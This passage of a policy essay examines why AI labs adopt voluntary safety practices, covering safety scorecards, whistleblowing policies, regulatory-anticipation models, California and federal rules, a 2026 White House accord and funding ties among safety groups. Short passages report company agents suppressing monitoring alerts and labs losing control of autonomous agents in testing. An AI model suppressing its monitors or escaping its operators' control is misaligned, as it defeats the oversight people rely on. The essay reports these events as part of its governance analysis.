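| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | No | 5.6 |
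| Meta | D+ (1.32) | No | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | No | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | No | 0.5 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | No | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No | 0.5 |

The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it can't verify what companies report, and that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice. Where it found no information about a feature of a whistleblowing policy, it gave zero. A company can therefore raise its marks by publishing documents, which often takes less effort than the rest of a safety practice. The Institute also isn't neutral. One indicator records whether a company answered its survey, and another whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

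Low marks have not led to much visible improvement. Of the eight companies the Institute had also graded in December 2025, one had a higher grade by the summer, three had the same grade and four had a lower one. Two new indicators, on military use and on safety incidents, may explain some of the decline. Meta rose from D to D+ after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but the reviewers linked its change of attitude to a change of leadership. The Institute also observed that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which suggests that regulation may have mattered as much as reputation.

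Some companies did the opposite. xAI was one of five leading companies that answered the winter survey (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), but it did not answer the summer one, and its grade fell from D to F. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) led with the news that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development. The reviewers criticised Anthropic sharply for this, but it still came first, so the penalty for weakening a pledge was small on this scorecard.

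### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy tells staff how to report wrongdoing or danger, who will investigate, and what protects them from retaliation. It matters for AI safety because employees may be the first to learn that a lab has broken its own safety rules. It is also a good test of reputational motives, because publishing one costs little and requires no computing power.

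OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy first, in October 2024, after a scandal. That May, critics had attacked it for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned, as The Information recounted. In July, insiders complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever barring such disclosures before it published the policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

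On 30 July 2025, AIWI started a campaign asking AI labs to publish at least their whistleblowing policies, and preferably also figures on how the systems worked, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists more than 30 organisations and experts as backers, including Transparency International, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. AIWI argued that labs had nothing to lose, since such policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets.

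In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company handles other misconduct under policies it has not released. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) welcomed this promise as a first among frontier developers.

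On 12 January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a thirteen-page version. The new policy makes AI safety concerns a separate category, with examples such as violations of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It also promises to check on the employee again after closing a case of retaliation, discrimination or harassment. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the campaign group AIWI judged that the revision fully or partly met eight of the group's thirteen recommendations, but found no route of appeal and no clear statement that staff could enforce the promises in court.

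The campaign's other four targets (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral) had not published full policies by June 2026. One AI company, which AIWI declined to name, had sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter.

It's hard to say how much the campaign contributed even to the two successes. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when it received the group's assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic had said in the Institute's survey that it planned to share more about its policy. By then the campaign was under way, but California had also adopted SB 53, which requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, praised Anthropic for acting without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is fair with respect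 to publication, since SB 53 does not require a lab to publish its internal policy. But a lab that must set up a channel anyway can publish the rules for it with little extra work.

The campaign and the scorecard were also connected sources of pressure. AIWI helped the Institute research whistleblowing policies, and Russell backed the campaign and sat on the grading panel.

Labs may have refused to publish their policies for fear of embarrassment, since outsiders can find the faults in a policy only once they can read it. Labs may also worry about encouraging leaks. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

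If the main risk of publishing a policy is embarrassment, Spence's reasoning suggests that labs with weak policies will keep them private. The Institute's ratings support this only in part. xAI and Mistral scored very low, but Google's unpublished policy scored 5.6, slightly above OpenAI's published one, though Google's score relies partly on its own survey answers. So published policies aren't reliably better than unpublished ones. A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. The Institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. They criticized Meta most, because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir.

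Publishing figures on outcomes would be a stronger signal, because a lab that punishes people who speak up would find that awkward. Every company in the Institute's ratings scored zero on measuring whether its system works.

### Which audiences can move a lab

A sceptic can object that reputation is a weak motive because people compare models on quality and price, seldom choose one for its developer's safety record, and mostly couldn't name any lab's grade. The scorecard results give this objection some support, since several labs kept competing successfully while their grades fell.

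One reply is that a lab also depends on investors and staff, who may care more. Investors have a financial reason to care, because misconduct leads to fines and lawsuits. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. The reports may not have caused the difference, since well-run companies may simply attract more of them. AIWI could also mention that Trillium Asset Management, a shareholder, asked Google to have its whistleblowing policies reviewed. But Google still hasn't published a full policy, and one investor's request is weak evidence that investors as a group reward safety. SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of about $250 billion in February 2026, two months after the Institute gave xAI a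 D, but Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the price doesn't show what an independent investor would have paid.

The evidence about staff is better. OpenAI's current and former employees made its exit agreements a public scandal, and the company dropped the equity condition and later published its policy. Staff can also press a lab directly by resigning or threatening to, whatever outsiders think of it. In this case public and staff pressure worked together, and OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation more than to improve on a good one. AIWI sees the same pattern at Volkswagen and Apple, which published their policies after damaging disclosures or public pressure.

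Scandal does not always have this effect. Former employees have publicly embarrassed both Meta and Google, but neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied when Transformer asked whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies.

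## Regulatory anticipation: preparing, shaping and forestalling

A lab's safety practices also affect how governments treat it. The decision rule includes this effect as G, the gain in dealing with regulation, which a lab can seek from three motives.

A lab that expects a rule may prepare by adopting the practice early, which spreads the work over several years. A lab may also try to shape the coming rule to resemble what it already does, by developing a practice, explaining it to officials and offering it as a model. Or a lab may try to forestall a rule by adopting the practice so that voters and legislators will think the problem is under control and stop asking for a law. Economists often call this last strategy "preemption", but in American law that word means a federal rule that overrides state laws.

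A lab can have all three motives at once. For example, its lawyers may prepare for a bill that its lobbyists still hope to defeat. But the motives lead to different behaviour at particular moments, so outsiders may be able to tell them apart.

| Motive | While legislators debate a bill | After the bill passes | If the bill fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Asks for clear wording and time to comply | Carries on with small changes | Drops whatever only the bill would have required |
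| Shaping | Offers its own policy as a model and supports bills that match it | Carries on almost unchanged while rivals catch up | Keeps the practice and offers it to the next legislature |
| Forestalling | Cites its voluntary practice as a reason not to legislate | Does the minimum | Weakens the practice once the demand for a law fades |

A lab's statements to legislators during the debate are the most useful evidence of its motive, because a lab that was preparing for a bill and a lab that was trying to forestall it may both cut back their safety measures when the bill fails. Support for a bill is harder to interpret, since a lab may support a mild bill to prevent a severe one.

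The economists Innes and Sam (2008) studied an American programme of voluntary pollution cuts and listed other possible reasons for such restraint. A company may hope to shape regulation by bringing about stricter standards that burden its rivals more. It may also want to avoid later liability or attract fewer inspections under existing laws.

### A model of forestalling

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats campaigning for a law as costly to the public, who must organise, inform themselves and lobby. People will campaign only if the law would benefit them by more than the campaign costs. Companies can therefore forestall the law by restraining themselves just enough that its remaining benefits would not exceed that cost.

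As an invented example, suppose labs could take ten safety steps. The first is worth 19 units to the public, the second 17, and so on down to 1 for the tenth, for a total of 100. Each step costs the labs 5. A campaign for a law requiring all ten would cost the public 16 and be certain to succeed.

If the labs do nothing, the public spends 16 campaigning for a law that gains it 100 and costs the labs 50. If the labs instead take the first six steps voluntarily, they pay 30 and the public gains 84. The law would then add only the last four steps, worth 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 16 to the public, which is what the campaign would cost. The public therefore has no reason to campaign, and the labs save 20. Five steps would be too few, because the other five would be worth 25, more than the cost of the campaign.

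The public is no worse off in this example, because it gets 84 from the voluntary steps and would have got 84 from the law after paying for the campaign. Companies usually keep a competitor out by making entry unprofitable, but here they deter campaigners by giving them much of what they want.

The result changes if the campaign might fail, because the public then compares the cost of 16 with the value of the law multiplied by the chance of winning it.

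| Chance that a campaign wins the law | Voluntary steps needed to prevent it | Cost to the labs | Benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 6 | 30 | 84 |
| 25 percent | 2 | 10 | 36 |
| 16 percent or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Labs that only want to forestall a law will do less as the law becomes less likely, and nothing once it is unlikely enough. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for this link in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their toxic releases when the threat grew.

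The model fits AI less well in two ways. First, when legislators drop a bill, even labs that took no steps benefit, so each lab has a reason to leave the effort to the others. A joint pledge is one way to address this. Second, the example assumes that the public knows how many steps the labs have taken. If the labs take two and the public believes they have taken six, nobody campaigns, and forestalling harms the public, which gets 36 instead of 84.

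### Whether voluntary measures reduce the demand for laws

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the idea with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary measure by companies and asked again. The measure was either deep, with containers made of 70 percent recycled material, or shallow, with 30 percent, and either every company or only half took part.

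Modest voluntary measures made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry joined. In a summary for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) reported simulations based on the results. Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent when the whole industry adopted a shallow measure, and 4 percent when it adopted a deep one. The shallow measure therefore had about four-fifths of the deep one's effect. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may work, which may make it more important for independent bodies to audit companies and publish their findings.

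If people respond to AI in the same way, labs gain the most politically from a pledge that many companies sign and that asks little of each. The 2024 Seoul commitments came close to this, with many signatories and loose wording on outside evaluations.

But AI may be different, because recycled plastic is familiar and people have little reason to suspect a hidden danger in it. An announcement can also have the opposite effect by alerting people to a problem they had not thought of as a matter for law, as some experiments on corporate practices suggest.

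Surveys on AI suggest that the public is harder to reassure. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of rules with varying features. Across seven countries, respondents on average preferred government to private authority, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans showed no significant preference. In an American poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65 percent wanted mandatory government review of the most capable models and 22 percent preferred voluntary review. The Institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 percent of adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly for the companies'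 benefit, and 9 percent thought they were mainly to protect the public.

These surveys measure what people prefer, not whether voluntary promises change what they demand. A direct test would describe the labs' commitments to half the respondents and then compare the two halves' support for a law. The closest evidence in the record is a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In it, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Most respondents were still worried after three years of pledges, although nobody knows how strong the demand for a law would have been without them.

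### From company policy into law

The administration presented the pledges seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 as a step towards government action, but critics doubted it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew (2023) that officials might feel blocked by a split Congress and "want to look like they're doing something, but there's no teeth here". On her reading, the pledges forestalled little, because Congress was unlikely to pass a law anyway.

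SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules belonged to the federal government. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Both companies had already promised much of what the bill's supporters cared about, including tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was therefore willing to promise safety tests but opposed this way of making them compulsory. That fits an attempt to forestall regulation, although a sincere preference for one national rule would also explain it. Anthropic's conduct looks more like an attempt to shape regulation.

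After vetoing the bill, Newsom set up a working group to study ways of governing AI and recommend best practices, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). This led to SB 53, which was built around the safety frameworks that the leading labs already published. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August 2025 proposing that California treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

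New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to write and publish a safety framework, which most of them had already done.

The EU's Code, published in July 2025, also requires each signatory to write its own safety framework, but signatories must share it with the EU's AI Office. Independent experts drafted the Code, and AI companies took part in the consultations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, saying that the Code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. Preparing for regulation is enough to explain why the others signed, because the Act would bind them either way and the Code offered a recognised way to comply. Meta had published its own safety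 framework that February, so its refusal shows that a company can accept a practice and still resist an official version of it.

### State laws and the federal government

The prospects of a national law were weaker. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI in January 2025. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing his advisers to draft legislation for a single national framework. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect as planned in January 2026, but the order made it less certain that state laws would last.

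In June 2026 the same administration issued Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models to the government for assessment. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, called it the first federal review framework for such models and noted that it was voluntary.

Labs meanwhile became more willing to support legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the New York law while asking for a national one, and in September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. This support could be sincere, since a rule that binds every lab removes the competitive disadvantage of adopting safety measures alone, and OpenAI had just discovered what its own agents could do. But a national law may also preempt state laws, in which case a lab that supports it could be trying to replace stricter state rules with milder federal ones.

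The test of a lab's motive is whether it would still support the national bill if the bill left state laws in place. A lab that wants its rivals to face the same rules should still support it, though it may object to the paperwork, but a lab that mainly wants to escape state laws has no reason to. The public would mostly prefer to keep the states involved. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16 percent of voters would bar states from regulating AI, and half would let them act until Congress passes federal rules.

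### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

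The companies promised four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* described in detail:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems;
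- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal and external reviewers and oversees the repairs.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. They wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law required them.

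On paper, the Accord goes further than SB 53, which requires neither an outside auditor nor a board committee. But it is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor and sets no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own evaluator and decide what the evaluator sees. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses a definition of accountability that requires an outsider who can observe what an organisation does and a competent body that can demand an explanation and impose consequences. An auditor under the Accord may be able to observe the company, but the company explains itself to a committee of its own board, and no one outside the company can impose a penalty under the agreement.

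The Accord could help companies prepare for regulation, shape it or forestall it. Companies that expect audits to become compulsory can practise them first. The sentence about codifying the steps could lead Congress to start from a text the companies have already accepted. A joint promise by the best-known labs, announced at the White House, is also the sort of measure that reduced support for laws in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. The Accord was narrower than it might have been, because Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 pledges, did not sign. Even so, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those at the meeting.

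A rival explanation is that governments settle for voluntary agreements when they cannot impose anything stronger. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considered schemes in which a government offers companies publicity and modest help if they meet environmental goals. Earlier economists had treated these agreements as a cheap way to head off regulation, but Lyon argued that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. This resembles Bender's reading of the 2023 pledges and fits 2026 better. Trump favoured rapid development, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. The companies had little federal legislation to fear that autumn, so the Accord may have been as much as Washington could produce.

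It has had some effect since, because programmes that bring outside evaluators into the labs have cited it. Those programmes might have existed anyway, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators more than two weeks before the signing.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. His office alleged that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

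Bonta made two claims under general laws that any company might face. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people. California wants a court to order changes in the company's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stressed that no court had yet ruled on either claim.

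In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

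The suit changes what a lab can expect to gain from voluntary safety practices. A prosecutor can treat a promise that reassures legislators as a false statement, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. He also used OpenAI's disclosures against it, citing its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Innes and Sam suggested that voluntary pollution cuts might lead officials to treat firms more gently. If OpenAI's cooperation and disclosure were meant to have the same effect, they were not enough to prevent this suit.

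Labs might respond by keeping their promises more carefully. They might also promise and publish less, which would be worse for safety, and a court that punished labs only for failing to do what they said would encourage this. The nuisance claim is less likely to have this effect, because it concerns the danger itself and would apply even to a lab that had promised nothing.

### Uptake and the likelihood of regulation

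If labs adopted safety ideas mainly to forestall regulation, they would do more when a law looked likely and less when it did not. The early record partly fits this pattern. Companies made the White House pledges in 2023, when US and European governments were working on AI rules, and they made the Seoul commitments later, while California was debating SB 1047. But some adoption came earlier, such as the outside tests of GPT-4 and Claude.

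The change of administration in January 2025 provides a better test, because the threat of federal regulation receded within days. Amazon did not openly abandon responsible AI. On 28 January it answered a question about its voluntary commitments by listing eight dimensions of its approach, from fairness to transparency, according to emails published by the Brennan Center (2025), a legal research institute. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence either way. Companies also continued to publish safety frameworks throughout 2025, which is stronger evidence.

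The forestalling theory can still explain this, because the threat of regulation had moved to California and the EU. The Future of Life Institute noted that several companies published or improved their frameworks as deadlines there approached. Labs that were only forestalling would have had little reason to improve a framework after the law had passed, so the improvements fit preparation better.

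By contrast, four leading labs, including Anthropic, had weakened their pledges to pause development by mid-2026. No American law required such a pause. Anthropic changed its policy in February, two months after Trump's order against state laws. This timing fits the model, in which labs do less as the threat of regulation fades. Competition could explain the change at least as well, because rivals were advancing quickly and keeping a pledge to pause would set a lab back more than almost any other promise.

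In the summer of 2026 uptake rose again, after the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI several reasons to act at once. Congress was unlikely to act, so the model predicts that a lab that cared only about forestalling a federal law would have done very little. But OpenAI delayed its largest training run and paid for much wider monitoring.

The record therefore supports preparation better than forestalling as an explanation. Labs kept and improved what the new laws required, and retreated mainly on promises that no law enforced. This evidence covers only a handful of companies and one sequence of events, whereas Maxwell and colleagues could compare toxic releases under many levels of regulatory threat.

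### Tested material or rules written by the regulated

Supporters of voluntary practice say that it gives lawmakers something to work from. Nobody in 2023 knew what a good safety framework should contain, and a legislature that had fixed the details then might have got them wrong. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) supports the voluntary approach with a formal model of companies racing to develop AI. In the model, punishing all risky conduct could hold back useful innovation, and it worked better to let companies choose whether to make a commitment and then penalise those that broke it. Because this result depends on the penalties, it supports a law such as SB 53, which makes a company answerable for its own framework, much more than it supports the White House pledges or the Accord, which set no penalty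 for companies that break their word.

The opposing worry is that if legislatures copy existing practice, they will require only what companies have already agreed to do. SB 53 gives this some support. It is much less demanding than SB 1047, and the final law dropped the yearly independent audits that a summer 2025 draft would have required from 2030.

But the labs were not the only influence on SB 53. METR, an outside group, did much of the work on the frameworks that the law made compulsory. The law also protects whistleblowers, as SB 1047 would have done, and OpenAI had opposed that bill. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, argues that a match between a law and an industry's wishes does not prove that the industry captured the legislators. The study found that in public comments on AI to American federal policymakers, businesses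 cited less evidence of every type than other groups and relied mostly on websites. It suggests that the risk of captured information came from a few organisations that repeatedly submitted their own research. However, formal comments are only one channel of influence, and the study acknowledges that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

The stronger objection is that private regulation may keep governments from learning to regulate AI themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis of private oversight for frontier AI, warns that effective private regulation can crowd out public regulation and stunt the state's own expertise. It adds that the two can reinforce each other, since a standing threat of government intervention can keep private regulation honest. California's suit suggests how much the state still depends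 on the companies for information. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of autonomous agents during testing, a count that came from OpenAI.

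## Shared funders and personal ties

The fourth feature of a proposal is whether the people behind it share funders or personal ties with the lab. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of outside work on AI safety, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and one of Open Philanthropy's founders now works at Anthropic. Ties like these could affect whether a lab adopts a proposal in several ways.

- Information: the lab's staff hear of an idea early, from someone who can explain it.
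- Trust: the lab shows people it knows what it would hide from strangers, such as code or unreleased models.
- Leverage: a funder or director makes refusal expensive by withholding money or voting against the managers.
- Conflict of interest: the influence runs the other way, and an outsider who depends on the lab asks for less or criticises it more gently.
- No effect: people who already agree fund and hire one another, and the lab would have adopted the practice anyway.

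These possibilities should produce different evidence. If leverage matters, a lab should behave differently after the funding ends or the board seat is lost. If trust matters, a lab should give deeper access to evaluators it knows than to others. A conflict of interest should affect what outsiders propose and publish. The possibility that a tie does nothing is the hardest to exclude, because nobody can observe what the lab would have done without it. The best substitute is to compare the lab with others that lack the tie.

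### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work jointly with another director. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the work the money would pay for.

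Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups that worried about AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees.

The board seat also gave Open Philanthropy some leverage, since by early 2018 OpenAI listed only four directors: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Karnofsky and Sam Altman. The grant itself gave it less leverage, since Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue, and a participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* recalled that Altman would have been content if the funder had declined. By that account, OpenAI did not sell the seat, and a threat to withdraw the grant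 would have had little effect.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI had gained an endorsement as a safety-minded venture as well as money, and described the deal as "mutual validation". By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records that in October 2017 the funder recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a much older safety organisation. This was an eighth of OpenAI's grant. Hoffman's reading is compatible with the funder's own, because Open Philanthropy openly hoped that a partnership with a leading lab would make safety research more respectable.

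The seat's effect is much less clear. Open Philanthropy's first question for its own follow-up was whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in OpenAI's activities. A commenter in the online discussion said that Karnofsky had encouraged the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but that a director's influence is hard to establish. No public evidence connects the seat to a particular safety practice. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, before OpenAI's best-documented early uptake of an outside idea, the test of GPT-4 by ARC Evals. Leverage from the seat therefore can't explain that test, though personal acquaintance might.

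### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

In its 2017 announcement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Four years later, the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. One household had included the head of a leading safety funder, the future chief executive of the first lab to adopt a scaling policy, and Christiano, a principal designer of such policies. These ties would have made it very easy to share information and build trust. But these people had shared many views for years, so we would expect them to be close even if the ties had no effect of their own.

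Investment added a financial link. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety groups, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also took part. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises Forbes' reporting that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit," Moskovitz wrote. That removes the motive of private profit, but the foundation can still make more grants if its Anthropic shares rise in value.

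Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president. In October 2023, when he publicly defended scaling policies, he disclosed the marriage and a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He presented the policies as a compromise with people whose views differed from his. When critics objected that the compromise left out people who wanted more caution than he did, he replied that he had meant those who wanted less, because agreement with them seemed most likely to produce progress. Someone with no ties to a lab might have reasoned the same way, so his reply doesn't prove a conflict of interest.

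Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025 and later gave public reasons for its 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In mid-2025, Wikipedia's article on Open Philanthropy still listed him on its board, alongside Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. If the entry was right, he was helping to govern a funder of outside safety groups while working for a lab.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It took a seat on a grantee's board in 2017, but its conflict-of-interest policy now generally encourages people who might join a grantee's board to consider being observers or simply giving detailed feedback instead. The policy also forbids staff to trade shares on a restricted list, though this covers only their personal investments, not the holdings of the foundation that supplies the money.

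It has funded many of the groups that measure AI or propose safeguards, including the Alignment Research Center and Apollo Research. The grants can be large for small organisations. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists general support of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 for the non-profit, which studies trends in AI.

### METR's money

METR matters most here because it promoted scaling policies and also assesses the labs that adopted them. It takes no payment from labs, so it depends mainly on donors. METR lists the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as its first institutional-scale funder. Its other listed funders include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences; individuals from the trading firm Jane Street; pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's; and the British government's AI Security Institute.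 It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR's funding has grown quickly. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compared this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, but the figures aren't directly comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. Protos annualised the sum to $142 million, which assumes that donors will commit as much every six months.

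METR's rule on gifts from lab staff has become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an undated appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, except senior decision-makers, and kept such gifts below half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. It names several individual donors without giving employers, dates or sums, so it is unclear whether any lab employee gave under the older rule.

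The current rule applies to employees and doesn't mention investors. Two of METR's listed funders are linked to early Anthropic investors. Eric Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Tallinn has supplied most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. It is unclear whether either man still holds Anthropic shares or how much each has contributed to METR.

Labs also give METR resources it would otherwise have to buy. METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* described these credits as an exchange for help in testing models. A lab could stop supplying them after an unwelcome report. METR has not hidden this problem, as Barnes listed free access among the examples of its conflicting incentives. But METR's public account of its funding does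 not state how much the credits are worth, which makes the dependence difficult to measure.

### The charge of a closed network

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed admitting outside evaluators to the labs, and Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement with METR. Kevin Bass, a Substack author, then accused Anthropic and METR of belonging to the same financial network. Bass (2026) argued that Good Ventures is the network's overwhelming funder and that most of Good Ventures' portfolio is now Anthropic stock, which he valued at more than $7.7 billion. In his view, the evaluators' funding therefore depends on Anthropic's success. He added that the same money supports the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose warnings about AI increase demand for the regulation that the evaluators want. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

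Protos did not verify the charge, and some parts of it are better supported than others. Moskovitz has confirmed that the foundation holds Anthropic shares. A rough upper estimate of their value is $7.7 billion, based on Forbes's figure of up to 0.8 percent for the donated stake and Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't name Anthropic. Coefficient Giving has given the Tarbell Center $3.7 million in two direct awards and, by the Center's own account, supplied most of its funding as of 2025. The Center says donors don't control its reporting.

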